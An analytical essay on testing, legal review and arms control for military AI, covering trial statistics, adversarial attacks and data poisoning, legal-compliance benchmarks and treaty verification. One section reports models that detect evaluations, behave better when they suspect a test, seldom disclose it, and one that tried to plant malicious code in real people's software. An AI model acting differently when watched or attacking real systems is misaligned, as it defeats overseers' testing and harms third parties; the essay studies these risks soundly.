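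Buchan is more hopeful about what reviews can do under existing law. He sees them as a two-way process, in which reviewers set legal limits and also give commanders practical guidance on using a system lawfully. This suits AI better than a single verdict, because so much depends on where and how forces use it. For the process to work both ways, commanders would also have to report errors and changed conditions to the reviewers. In the tyre example, the soldiers at the front would be the first to see that the approval no longer matched actual conditions.

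National reviews could also reassure other states. Goussac and Liivoja regard this as one of the reviews' main purposes while no agreed system exists for checking military AI. They expect governments to explain when they review systems and by what standards, but not to publish the results. France has proposed that states exchange information on their procedures and define best practices together. That would help governments without a procedure set one up, but it would not let a rival check whether another state's stockpiled munitions run the version that the lawyers approved.

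## Opacity and the limits of testing

Legal reviewers and stability analysts both depend on a forecast of what a system will do. The loitering munition's 18 percent risk of attacking a civilian vehicle was based on error rates from trials, and Kent's index requires an estimate of how many submarines a tracking program can find. Engineers can make such forecasts much more confidently for a shell than for a trained model.

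### Shells and trained networks

A shell obeys known laws of motion, so an engineer can calculate roughly where it will land from its weight, shape and launch speed, the firing angle and the wind. Test crews then fire many shells at the same setting and measure the scatter. They might find, for instance, that half the shells land within 50 metres of the aiming point. The army can also use these results for conditions it never tested, because a small change, such as a slightly stronger wind, only slightly changes where the shell lands. A guided missile is more complicated, but engineers can test its parts separately and usually know how each part fails. Even some autonomous weapons are predictable. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, put early versions of the Harpy in this group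 because those weapons do little more than track a radar signal.

No equations of this kind exist for a network that recognises tanks. Training adjusts millions of numbers until the network gives the right labels for a large set of example pictures. Engineers can read every number, but they can't work out which features of a picture matter. The network may have learned the outline of a turret, or it may have learned the churned mud around most of the tanks in the examples. Either way, it would do well in trials on muddy ground. Testers therefore can't safely predict how it will perform in conditions between those they tested, as they can with a shell. Simmons-Edler and colleagues call this problem brittleness, meaning that performance can drop sharply outside the conditions covered by the training data, even after changes that a person would consider irrelevant.

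In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained". Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues reply in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems* that predictability is a matter of degree, so someone still has to decide how much is enough. They would accept a highly unpredictable component if it could do hardly any harm. Their approach needs an estimate of how often a system fails, and without equations to calculate it from, that estimate has to come from trials.

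### What a clean record of trials proves

Suppose a weapon fails with probability p in each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. After a clean record, a tester can ask how large p could be before such a record would have been a surprise, by convention one with a chance below 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 trials without a failure, the tester can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 percent. Showing with the same confidence that it is below 0.1 percent takes 3,000 trials without a failure. If a few trials fail, the number required rises considerably.

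| Failures observed | Trials needed for "below 1 percent" | Trials needed for "below 0.1 percent" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | about 470 | about 4,700 |
| 2 | about 630 | about 6,300 |

Even 3,000 clean trials may not be enough for a legal reviewer. On the busy road in the earlier example, the munition marked 4.5 armoured vehicles on average and passed 2,000 civilian ones. If it mistakes 0.1 percent of civilian vehicles for armoured ones, it will mark two of them, and the chance of attacking a civilian vehicle will be 2 in 6.5, or 31 percent. To show that this chance is below 5 percent, the army would need about 25,000 clean trials.

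A trial here means showing the network one civilian vehicle. A single test flight over a car park with hundreds of vehicles counts for far fewer than hundreds of independent trials, because the vehicles are all seen in the same light and weather, from the same height and through the same camera. If the network copes with one of them, it will probably cope with the rest.

### Why war breaks the calculation

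The formula also holds only if the trials resemble the conditions of use. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a weapon whose makers train it on many landscapes but test it only in temperate Europe. If engineers keep adjusting the weapon until it passes at the test site, they may fit it to that site and make it worse in places that were in the training data but not in the field tests. An overall count can hide this problem. If 290 of 300 clean trials took place in clear weather and 10 in snow, the trials in snow show only that the failure rate there is below 26 percent. A reviewer who sees the breakdown can forbid use in snow, but can't forbid use in a condition that nobody thought of.

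An enemy will also deliberately look for ways to make the network fail. Putting tyres on tanks is a crude attempt at this. An army that captures a munition can run its network on thousands of altered pictures until it finds a pattern that makes the network classify a tank as an ambulance. If only one pattern in 10,000 does this, ordinary trials will almost certainly miss it. Once the enemy paints that pattern on every tank, the failure rate rises from 0.01 percent to nearly 100 percent. Blanchard and colleagues list such adversarial attacks among the hazards of autonomous weapons, together with data poisoning, in which someone plants corrupted examples in the training data. A poisoned network can pass every trial that doesn't include the pattern the saboteur chose.

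Each update restarts the count, because the old trials tested a different network. An army that runs 50 trials a day and updates its software every week has 350 trials for each version, and can never support a claim stronger than "below 0.9 percent". It can easily rerun stored pictures on a new version, but if its engineers used those pictures to correct earlier mistakes, a clean result shows mainly that they corrected those mistakes. Testers need a stock of pictures that the engineers never see.

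Identical copies of a network can also all fail at once. Suppose a thousand gunners each misjudge one vehicle in a hundred. If each of them meets one vehicle, they will make about ten mistakes in total and hardly ever more than 20. A thousand munitions running the same network could have the same average error rate but make no mistakes on 99 days and a thousand on the hundredth, when an unusual mixture of dust and low sun appears. Trials on ordinary days would not reveal this. Copies also weaken cross-checks. If every radar station in a warning network uses the same software, agreement between two stations is poor evidence that an attack is real.

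### Legal judgement in language models

Image recognition can be tested against a right answer, such as whether a vehicle is a tank. Language models that propose military action are harder to test because they have to apply rules such as proportionality. Two groups of experiments have tried to measure how well they do this.

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests nine models on 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names of countries, places and weapons removed. The scenarios include human shields, heritage sites, and military targets close to protected buildings. Each model was asked for a course of action. Specialists in military law turned the legal rules into checklists, and three language models used them to judge the answers by majority vote. The compliance score is the share of opportunities to break a rule in which the model recommended a lawful action.

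| Type of model | Compliance score | Share of scenarios refused |
|---|---|---|
| Three leading commercial models | 85.0 to 92.0 percent | 8.1 to 18.4 percent |
| Three large open models | 75.6 to 82.2 percent | 2.9 to 5.1 percent |
| Three models small enough for a laptop | 31.0 to 38.5 percent | 0.7 to 1.5 percent |

Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score and Llama-3.2-3B the lowest. Across all nine models, disproportionate force made up 38 percent of the violations, attacks on protected sites 27 percent, indiscriminate attacks on civilians 19 percent and restricted weapons 11 percent. The commercial models mostly erred in difficult proportionality judgements. The small models often approved strikes on hospitals without mentioning that the law protects them.

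The small models matter because a device at the front may have no reliable link to a data centre. To fit a model on such a device, engineers often compress it by storing its numbers less precisely. When Li and colleagues cut the precision from 16 bits to 4, the compliance score of Llama-3.2-3B dropped from 31.0 to 7.5 percent. Its tactical score fell proportionally less, from 0.17 to 0.10. A user who judged the compressed model by its tactics could easily miss how far its legal compliance had fallen. A reviewer would need to test the compressed version, since approval of the original would be little evidence that the compressed version complies.

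Refusal was a poor sign of legal judgement. GPT-5.4 Pro refused more than twice as often as Claude Opus 4.6, but its answers complied with the law less often. All the commercial models refused scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, while no model refused any from the former Soviet region, although the violence and legal dilemmas were comparable.

Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, tested behaviour over a longer sequence of decisions with three older models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. In each of 90 simulated air wars, one model played all six governments for 14 turns. Each turn, a government chose three actions from a list of 30, which included strikes on five military targets, five civilian targets such as a hospital and a refugee camp, and five dual-use targets such as a bridge. The table gives the strikes on civilian targets. Its last column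 gives the calculated number of simulations that would have contained at least one such strike if the strikes had occurred independently of each other.

| Model | Civilian strikes per simulation | Simulations with at least one | Expected if strikes were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 3.47 | 67 percent | 97 percent |
| GPT-4o | 1.50 | about 33 percent | 78 percent |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.90 | 17 percent | 59 percent |

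The strikes came in clusters. Gemini attacked no civilian targets in most of its simulations, but in those where it attacked any, it attacked more than five on average. Perhaps one such strike provoked another, or a model that had once treated a hospital as a target was then more likely to justify attacking another. In either case, decisions within a simulation aren't independent, so the 3/n formula doesn't apply to them individually. Each simulation has to count as one trial, which leaves 30 trials for each model.

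A short test would also have understated the danger to civilians. Drinkall assigned each civilian or mixed target an estimate of civilian deaths based on past attacks, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential city. The average estimate for the targets the models chose rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Drinkall warns that the set-up may have encouraged aggression, since half of the available actions were strikes, and presents the results as a comparison between models, not a forecast of their behaviour in war.

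### A score of 92 percent in a legal review

A legal reviewer can't infer from a model's score of 92 percent what share of its proposals in a war would be unlawful. The share could be lower than 8 percent, because Li and colleagues chose scenarios with legal traps in them, and most targets in a war between regular armies are easier. It could also be higher, because a staff officer's information is often worse than what a written scenario provides. Performance dropped steeply when the researchers removed or contradicted parts of the information.

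The score is also less precise than its decimal place suggests. If each scenario counts as one occasion, the margin of error is about five percentage points either way, which is more than the gap between Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro. Both models were also among the three judges. The checklists and majority vote limit any favouritism towards their own answers but don't rule it out.

Every attack has to be lawful, so a reviewer can't approve a model just because it usually proposes lawful ones. The reviewer needs to know how many unlawful proposals get past the officer who checks them. If 8 proposals in 100 are unlawful and the officer catches nine out of ten of those, 0.8 in 100 get through. Better models may make errors that are harder to catch, such as misjudging proportionality. An officer can look up a hospital on a map but has to redo a proportionality judgement from the beginning,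 and automation bias makes officers less likely to do so.

The results are still useful for ruling models out. A reviewer has good reason to reject a model that complies 31 percent of the time, whatever the margin of error. Models that named the relevant legal constraints more often also complied more often, and Li and colleagues infer that most violations happened because the model had not noticed the constraint. An army using one of the remaining models could therefore require a separate program to compare every proposed target with a list of hospitals, schools and heritage sites before an officer sees it. This check would do little to ensure proportionality, and the list would have to be current, as the strike in Minab showed.

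### Models that suspect a test

An image classifier gives the same answer to the same picture in a trial and in a war, but a large language model may behave differently because it can pick up signs that a situation is artificial, such as an overly tidy scenario or a temptation that is too convenient. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, found that in 96 percent of the runs of one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

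A model that considers whether it is being tested may not behave differently as a result, but OpenAI found that awareness of being tested had already influenced the results of tests meant to show whether models behave as intended. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 took a tempting but illegitimate shortcut in 34 percent of runs. The rate dropped to 7 percent when a line at the start of the instructions stated that the task was part of a benchmark of behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57 to 53 percent. The author ran the experiment in a couple of days on a single task and calls the result very tentative. If it holds more widely, a test that the model recognises could understate bad behaviour about fivefold.

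More trials don't correct this kind of error. Three thousand trials without a failure would show that the model fails less than once in a thousand times when it suspects a test, but not how it behaves when it doesn't. Testers can't rely on the model to mention its suspicion either. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified an evaluation 80 percent of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3 percent of interactions.

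Models also mistake real situations for simulated ones. In July 2026, during an AISI test of hacking skills, Claude Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in software belonging to real people unconnected with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulations and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. They advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model believes that nothing is real. This advice is especially relevant to armies, whose staff will use a planning model mostly in exercises. A model that mistook a war for another exercise might propose strikes as it would in an exercise.

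An army can reduce the problem by hiding test cases among routine work, using real data from past operations. It can also measure the problem, as peralice did, by running the same case with and without a sign that it is a test. A large difference between the two would be a reason for the reviewer not to trust the ordinary test results.

### Remedies

Interpretability researchers try to explain a network's inner workings in concepts people understand. If they fully succeeded, an engineer could predict a network's behaviour from its structure, as one can predict a shell's path from the laws of motion. Fujimoto and Benz judge that the methods cannot yet provide conclusive evidence that AI experts would generally accept.

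Developers already use interpretability tools. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had an investigator with these tools examine records of the model's behaviour, and a second AI model scored what the tools showed. In 43 percent of the records, the readings linked the model's sense of being in a test to a concrete choice, compared with 32 to 36 percent for earlier models. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic did not report whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The tools found something that the model's answers alone might have hidden, but a reviewer would also need to know the size of the effect.

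For now, interpretability tools are most useful for choosing trials. If a tool suggests that a network uses mud to identify tanks, testers can show it tanks on clean concrete. If the network fails, they have found a fault that random trials might have missed. If the tool finds nothing suspicious, that is weak evidence of safety, because the tool may have overlooked something.

Narrower conditions of use help even when no one understands how the network works, because they make the battlefield more like the trials and reduce the number of chances to fail. Suppose 300 trials without an error support an error rate below 1 percent for each civilian vehicle. A munition that searches for an hour and passes 200 civilian vehicles could wrongly mark up to two of them as targets on average. If a time limit cuts the number of vehicles it passes to five, that average falls to at most 0.05. But the munition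 will also find fewer tanks, so commanders will press for wider limits.

Engineers can build some limits into the weapon. Blanchard and colleagues list geofencing (which stops a weapon from operating outside a set area), time limits on operation, and remote deactivation. A clock that disarms the warhead after ten minutes is simple, and engineers can test it as they would a fuse, however opaque the network is. The other two are easier to defeat. An enemy who jams satellite navigation can mislead a geofence, and remote deactivation needs a radio link, which armies often expect to lose when they choose an autonomous weapon. Such limits help less with decision-support software, because an officer can act on its advice anywhere.

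Monitoring after fielding continues the trials under real conditions, which no test site can fully reproduce. AISI's *The monitorability of frontier AI systems* (2026) explains that monitoring can detect mistakes and unauthorised actions and trigger automatic safeguards or a human review, but that many of the techniques are new and their limits poorly understood. AISI's companion piece, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), adds that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

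War makes monitoring harder still because armies often don't learn what they hit. If an army notices only one failure in five, 300 uses with no observed failure provide only as much evidence as 60 fully observed ones, and support a failure rate below 5 percent instead of 1 percent. Investigators on the ground would improve this estimate more than better software would. Monitoring also finds a fault only after the weapon has done harm, and if many identical copies are in use, the first sign may be a thousand failures at once. An army could reduce that risk by fielding a few munitions first. More worryingly, Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that governments unsure how well their AI weapons work may look for a conflict in which to test them.

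### Human soldiers as a comparison

Defenders of military AI sometimes reply that human soldiers are opaque too. No one can examine a soldier's brain to see how he made a decision, and soldiers give unreliable accounts of why they fired. They also behave better when an inspector is watching. Armies still send them to war after limited training and testing.

The reply is right that opacity alone can't disqualify a weapon. If a network attacked civilian vehicles half as often as human gunners in the same conditions, rejecting it for being opaque would lead to more deaths. In some ways software is easier to examine than a soldier, because testers can put the same network through the same situation thousands of times and, after an accident, rerun the recorded data on the version that failed.

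But people have long experience of one another's mistakes. An instructor knows that tired, frightened or vengeful soldiers are dangerous, and can expect a recruit who learned to recognise tanks in a forest to recognise them in a desert. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give this change of terrain as an example of where a network may fail. Soldiers also differ from each other, so a thousand of them seldom all make the same mistake at once, and one may object when another is about to fire on an ambulance. A soldier who commits a crime can stand trial, which gives the others a reason to take care.

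Only measurement can show whether software makes fewer mistakes than people, and neither Li and colleagues nor Drinkall tested any people. Researchers could have officers answer the 136 scenarios under the same checklists, and show gunners the same video that the munition's network processes. A model that scored 92 percent would look like an improvement if officers scored 85 percent, but it would be a poor source of advice if they scored 99 percent. Even in the first case, the reviewer would still have to check whether the model's remaining errors cluster.

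## Dual use and the difficulty of saying what is limited

A legal reviewer examines a weapon that the reviewer's own army wants to use, but an agreement between states also has to cover systems that the other side keeps hidden and some that nobody has built yet. Its text must therefore say clearly what each side may still do. This is hard when a technology is dual use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. American officials ran into this problem in the 1970s, when they argued over which civilian technologies needed an arms control impact statement.

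### Telling military from civilian versions

Almost every weapon has a civilian counterpart, yet states have limited many weapons. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains why they have limited some and not others with two properties of a technology. *Distinguishability* is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. It depends on how the objects look, how they are made, where they are kept and how fast an owner could convert one version into the other. *Integration* is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, which depends partly on its cost.

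If the civilian and military versions of a technology look alike, a state needs more information to detect cheating. If the technology is widely used, sharing that information is more dangerous, because an inspector who comes to check one weapon also sees others. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also make material for bombs, so states need inspectors inside it. But nuclear plants are separate from most military activity, so inspectors learn little there about a state's tanks or aircraft. Vaynman and Volpe expect arms control to have the worst prospects when a technology is both hard to distinguish and widely used, a combination they call the "dead zone".

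They tested this on 24 weapon technologies. Some changed over time and count as two cases, which makes 29 cases in all. The table shows in how many cases states reached some agreement.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | 2 of 2 | 16 of 16 (3 imposed on defeated countries) |
| Hard to tell apart | 3 of 6 | 1 of 5 |

Distinguishability matters more than integration in these figures. States reached agreements in all 18 cases where outsiders could tell the military and civilian versions apart, but in only 4 of the 11 where they could not. However, an agreement counted here may cover very little, and the researchers knew each case's outcome when they rated the technology.

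Military and civilian uses of space technology became harder to tell apart between the 1960s and the late 1970s. In the 1960s satellites did few jobs, and American intelligence could identify their purposes fairly well. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit without requiring inspections. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also dock to sabotage it. The superpowers held three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons, but the talks failed. Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. The Americans insisted that it was civilian but struggled to find a way to prove it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify and that inspections might reveal too much about American satellites.

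The ratings are least convincing for chemistry and biology. Vaynman and Volpe rate chemical technology and modern biotechnology the same: each has few military uses and many civilian ones, and the two kinds of use are hard to tell apart. Yet they place chemistry among the technologies with few uses and biology in the dead zone. Those placements match the outcomes, since states inspect for chemical weapons but not for biological ones. Because the ratings are identical, something other than the two properties must explain why the treaties differ.

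AI is not among the 24 technologies. Vaynman and Volpe predict that it will fall into the dead zone, because the signs of military use lie inside the software and because both armies and companies will use AI for almost everything. But their rules for choosing cases exclude technologies, such as electricity, that only improve other weapons, and much military AI is of this kind. They also note that states have little to gain from limiting such technologies. Their prediction for AI is therefore an extrapolation, and applies better to AI as a whole than to a particular weapon that uses it.

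### What inspectors learn by the way

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, turned the danger of inspection into a mathematical model. One state could secretly build a new weapon, and its rival offers it concessions not to. Leaving out the lower value of later gains, the would-be cheat keeps the deal if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds within one period, and τ is the chance that monitoring catches an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the most the deal can offer the state beyond what it would get without one, G is how much the new weapon would improve the state's position without a deal, and k is the cost of the effort. The left side is the expected loss from cheating, because the deal ends when the rival catches the cheating or sees the finished weapon.

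Suppose S is 10, G is 50 and k is 1. Monitoring must catch at least 33 percent of attempts if an effort has a 10 percent chance of succeeding in each period, and at least 88 percent if that chance is 20 percent. A weapon that a state can build or convert quickly therefore needs much closer inspection.

More thorough inspections also reveal more about the other side's defences, and at some point the inspectors' government would rather attack than keep the deal. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. If that point came when inspections could catch 60 percent of attempts, the slower weapon in the example could still be limited by inspections that catch between 33 and 60 percent, but no level of inspection would work for the faster one.

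Air power between the world wars is a clear dual-use case. Factories could switch quickly from airliners to bombers, so a limit on air forces needed inspectors. The Allies knew that inspection could work because they had imposed it on Germany after 1918. Britain still resisted inspection at home. Its stocks of war material had run dangerously low, and the head of the navy did not want foreigners to see the "bareness of the cupboard". That sight would have made France doubt Britain's promise to defend it. Battleships, by contrast, took years to build in open yards where spies could count them, so the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 could limit them without inspectors.

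In Iraq, the trade-off was between verifying disarmament and protecting Saddam Hussein's life. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors needed to enter his palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and to question the Special Security Office, which had hidden such work before. The same office guarded Saddam, and the CIA had placed people in the inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. Iraq obstructed the inspectors at exactly these sites, and American officials took this as proof that it had something to hide, although it had ended its weapons programmes by 1996. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the 2003 war would not have happened without the trade-off. This is hard to establish because the United States also had other reasons for wanting Saddam gone.

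Their model also assumes that an inspector with enough access will always detect cheating. This is reasonable for a missile factory, but an inspector could copy every number in a trained network and still not know how the network would behave.

### How the chemical convention draws the line

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, addresses the problem of definition by banning every toxic chemical, and every ingredient for making one, unless the owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds a type and quantity that fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine and protection against gas. The ban also covers chemicals that are on none of the convention's lists, such as chlorine. Waterworks use chlorine widely, but it became an illegal weapon when Syrian forces dropped it on towns.

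Inspectors cannot judge intent at every chemical plant, so the convention also lists chemicals in three schedules, according to how dangerous they are and how much civilian industry needs them.

| Schedule | Example | Civilian use | Main rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sarin, mustard gas | Almost none beyond research and testing protective equipment | A country may hold one tonne in total |
| 2 | Thiodiglycol, one step away from mustard gas | Inks and dyes | Plants declare more than 1 tonne a year; routine inspection above 10 tonnes |
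| 3 | Phosgene, a gas of the First World War | Plastics | Plants declare more than 30 tonnes a year; possible inspection above 200 tonnes |

Inspectors may also visit large plants that make unlisted organic chemicals, because some of their equipment could make listed ones. The inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, not for a rival government, which eases the trade-off if states trust the organisation to keep secrets. Chemical companies pressed for more protection of their trade secrets during the negotiations. One result is that inspectors can set their analysers to report only chemicals in the OPCW's own database, so they can detect a trace of sarin without identifying a company's new pesticide.

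Any member can demand a challenge inspection of an undeclared site where it suspects cheating. The OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection only with a three-quarters majority within 12 hours. The inspected state must then let the team in, but it may first cover equipment, remove papers and log off computers. No state has asked for such an inspection in more than a quarter of a century. A government that asks may have to reveal how it came to suspect cheating, and a search that finds nothing would help the suspect.

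The convention has worked well where states declared their weapons. By 2023 the OPCW had overseen the destruction of all declared stockpiles, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. Syria, which joined in 2013, had declared only part of its arsenal. In January 2026, after Bashar al-Assad's government had fallen, inspectors reached one military base with undeclared items (OPCW, 2026). In August they verified the destruction of 42 undeclared bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026).

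The lists also go out of date. Soviet chemists developed the Novichok nerve agents during the Cold War, but states added them to Schedule 1 only after one was used in an attempted murder in Salisbury, England, in 2018. That is the only time states have updated the schedules. The ban by purpose covered Novichok weapons from the start, but companies and governments had no routine duty to declare the substances until they were listed.

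### A ban on germ weapons without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, defines its ban only by purpose. It forbids biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes. It has no list of controlled agents and no inspectorate, and it does not require states to open laboratories to inspection.

The Soviet Union was one of the three depositaries of the Biological Weapons Convention. Around the time it joined, it set up Biopreparat, an organisation that made real vaccines and medicines but also developed anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons. Tens of thousands of people worked in the Soviet programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the government blamed bad meat. Western governments learned the size of the programme from Vladimir Pasechnik, a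 laboratory director who defected in 1989. When British and American experts visited Biopreparat sites in 1991, their hosts had a peaceful explanation for most of what they saw. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme the following year. Russia agreed to more visits, but they soon stopped, and no Western team ever entered the military's own laboratories.

Governments spent more than six years negotiating a protocol that would have added declarations and visits to the convention. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, which ran to about 200 pages. Its negotiator argued that the measures would not catch a determined cheat but would put American biodefence and company secrets at risk. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the draft's inspections fell short of the lower limit and exceeded the upper one. Weeks later The New York Times revealed that the CIA had secretly built and tested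 a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet. Officials called this defensive research, but some arms control experts thought it broke the convention. Because the ban depends on purpose, they could disagree even about a bomb.

The two treaties differ partly because of the materials they cover. A chemical attack on an army takes tonnes of agent, so quantities are worth checking. Germs multiply, so a few grams in a freezer can become a stockpile in weeks, and a laboratory can destroy the evidence in an afternoon. Timing also contributed, because states signed the biological treaty in 1972, when the Soviet Union still refused foreign inspectors, and completed the chemical one after the Cold War.

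A working group is now trying again to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the group made progress on a body to follow new science but remained divided over export controls, with five negotiating days left before it had to report to a 2027 conference. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reports that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told the group on 7 December that the treaty still provided no way to verify compliance.

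### Is AI too general to limit?

Many people who doubt that arms control can work for AI compare AI to electricity. They say no army would give it up, and no treaty could separate its good uses from its bad ones. This is a convincing argument against banning all military AI.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, accept that AI is dual-use but argue that states could still limit particular military uses. In their reading of history, the success of arms control depends on how useful and how horrible a weapon seems, how clear the limit is, and whether states can tell if others comply. Lasers, which are used in shops, hospitals and tanks, support their argument. Vaynman and Volpe rate them as widely used in both civilian and military life, yet states banned those designed to blind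 people.

This reply is more useful for defining a limit than for checking compliance with it. A limit can be worded in three ways, and the Chemical Weapons Convention uses two of them.

A ban *by purpose* would forbid, for example, developing AI intended to attack people without human approval. It would cover future inventions, as the chemical weapons ban covered Novichok. But a model's intended use is even harder to infer than a chemical's, because a company may train the model before anyone has decided what it is for.

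A *list* would name models or chips that owners must declare, giving inspectors something to count. Several proposals for monitoring AI start with chips because they are physical objects. But a model is a file that someone can copy in minutes, as a laboratory can regrow a germ, and a slightly retrained version may no longer match the list. States took decades to add Novichok nerve agents to the Chemical Weapons Convention's list of chemicals, while leading AI companies replace their models within months.

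A limit *on a function* would allow the technology but forbid one thing a system does, such as attacking a target that no person has approved or launching a nuclear weapon. This matches Scharre and Lamberth's idea of limiting uses. Negotiators would still have to settle whether approval means a decision on each target or a single order to destroy every tank in a valley.

### One vision model in two drones

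Suppose a company sells a vision model that finds objects in pictures taken from the air and keeps a drone pointed at them. A farmer's drone uses it to find and spray weeds. An army's engineers label a few thousand pictures of vehicles, retrain the model in a day and put it in a drone with a warhead, leaving nearly all of the software unchanged.

| Wording of the limit | Farm drone | Attack drone | Evidence an inspector would need |
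|---|---|---|---|
| By purpose: no model intended for attacks without human approval | Allowed | Banned if the army intends such attacks | Orders, contracts, training pictures |
| By list: owners declare models above a certain size | Too small to be covered | Too small to be covered | None, because the list misses both |
| On a function: no weapon may strike a target that no person approved | Allowed, as it carries no weapon | Banned unless a person approves each target | The software in the drone at the time of use |

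A size limit suits the large models in data centres, but the model in this example has to run on a cheap chip in a small aircraft. A threshold low enough to cover it would also cover phones and cars.

Under a limit on purpose, the company would have to open its factory to inspectors to show that it was not secretly building armed drones. Vaynman and Volpe use drone factories to illustrate the risk. A visitor might copy the design of a valuable power system, or identify buildings to bomb in a war because they could make military drones.

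Defining the limit by function gives the clearest rule, and the warhead makes it fairly easy to tell an army's attack drone from a farmer's drone. But the rule still allows armies to keep attack drones that wait for an operator's approval. These look exactly like the forbidden drones, which attack without approval, and the difference may be a single setting. Vaynman and Volpe rate how hard it is to tell a weapon from a civilian product, but here an inspector has to tell one weapon from another.

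The speed of software changes makes this problem worse. An army that wanted to arm 10,000 farm drones would need warheads, fuses and weeks of work, which spies might notice. If it already had 10,000 armed drones that need human approval to attack, it could remove that requirement overnight with a software update. In Coe and Vaynman's model that is a high λ, so monitoring would have to catch almost every attempt. Inspectors would also need to see the drones' software, which might show an enemy how to fool or jam the drones. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a state log off its computers before a challenge inspection, but the same rule here would keep inspectors from the evidence, which is on the computers.

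Vaynman and Volpe suggest that for technologies in the dead zone, states should limit behaviour instead of possession and watch for the effects. States would give up less secrecy but would detect a violation only after the damage is done. This approach would suit a rule against attacking hospitals, since the ruins are visible, but it suits the approval rule less well. If a drone loses its radio link and then turns to follow a moving truck, nobody approved that turn, but an operator may have approved the truck as a target a minute earlier. The wreck will seldom show whether an operator did, and only the army that used the drone has the records.

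Limits are easier to define for some military systems. The Harpy, a weapon that dives on radars, has no civilian counterpart, so a limit could name weapons of its type. AI that could launch nuclear weapons is also a narrow use, confined to a few states, and a ban on it could be written in one sentence. But the ban would be hard to verify, because no nuclear power would show a rival the software that controls its missiles.

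### Limits set by the seller

Private companies already limit functions through their terms of use. Early in 2026 the US Defense Department asked Anthropic to let it use Claude for any lawful purpose. The company refused to drop its restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and on mass surveillance of Americans. These uses were at the centre of the dispute, according to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'*. No treaty in force bans autonomous weapons as such, so "any lawful purpose" would have left their use to the department's own reading of the law.

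The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that shuts a company out of defence work. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026) reports that on 27 August a federal judge in California found this to be "unlawful retaliation" and saw no meaningful threat to national security in the company's products. The Pentagon remained free to buy from someone else. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the Pentagon could not order other agencies to cut ties with Anthropic or forbid its contractors to do unrelated business with the company.

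In late September, a federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result in a separate case. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the court upheld the label, with one judge dissenting, and that Anthropic was considering its next step. The decision relies on a broad reading of a law on the security of government purchases. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* warns that other contractors may now keep such disputes quiet, in which case outsiders would learn less about what armies ask for.

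The Pentagon has a serious argument that in a democracy, elected governments, not companies, should decide how the armed forces fight, and that officers cannot make plans that depend on a supplier who may object in the middle of a war. But Anthropic knows better than the Pentagon where its model fails, and a company that considers its product too unreliable for a task has good reason not to sell it for that task.

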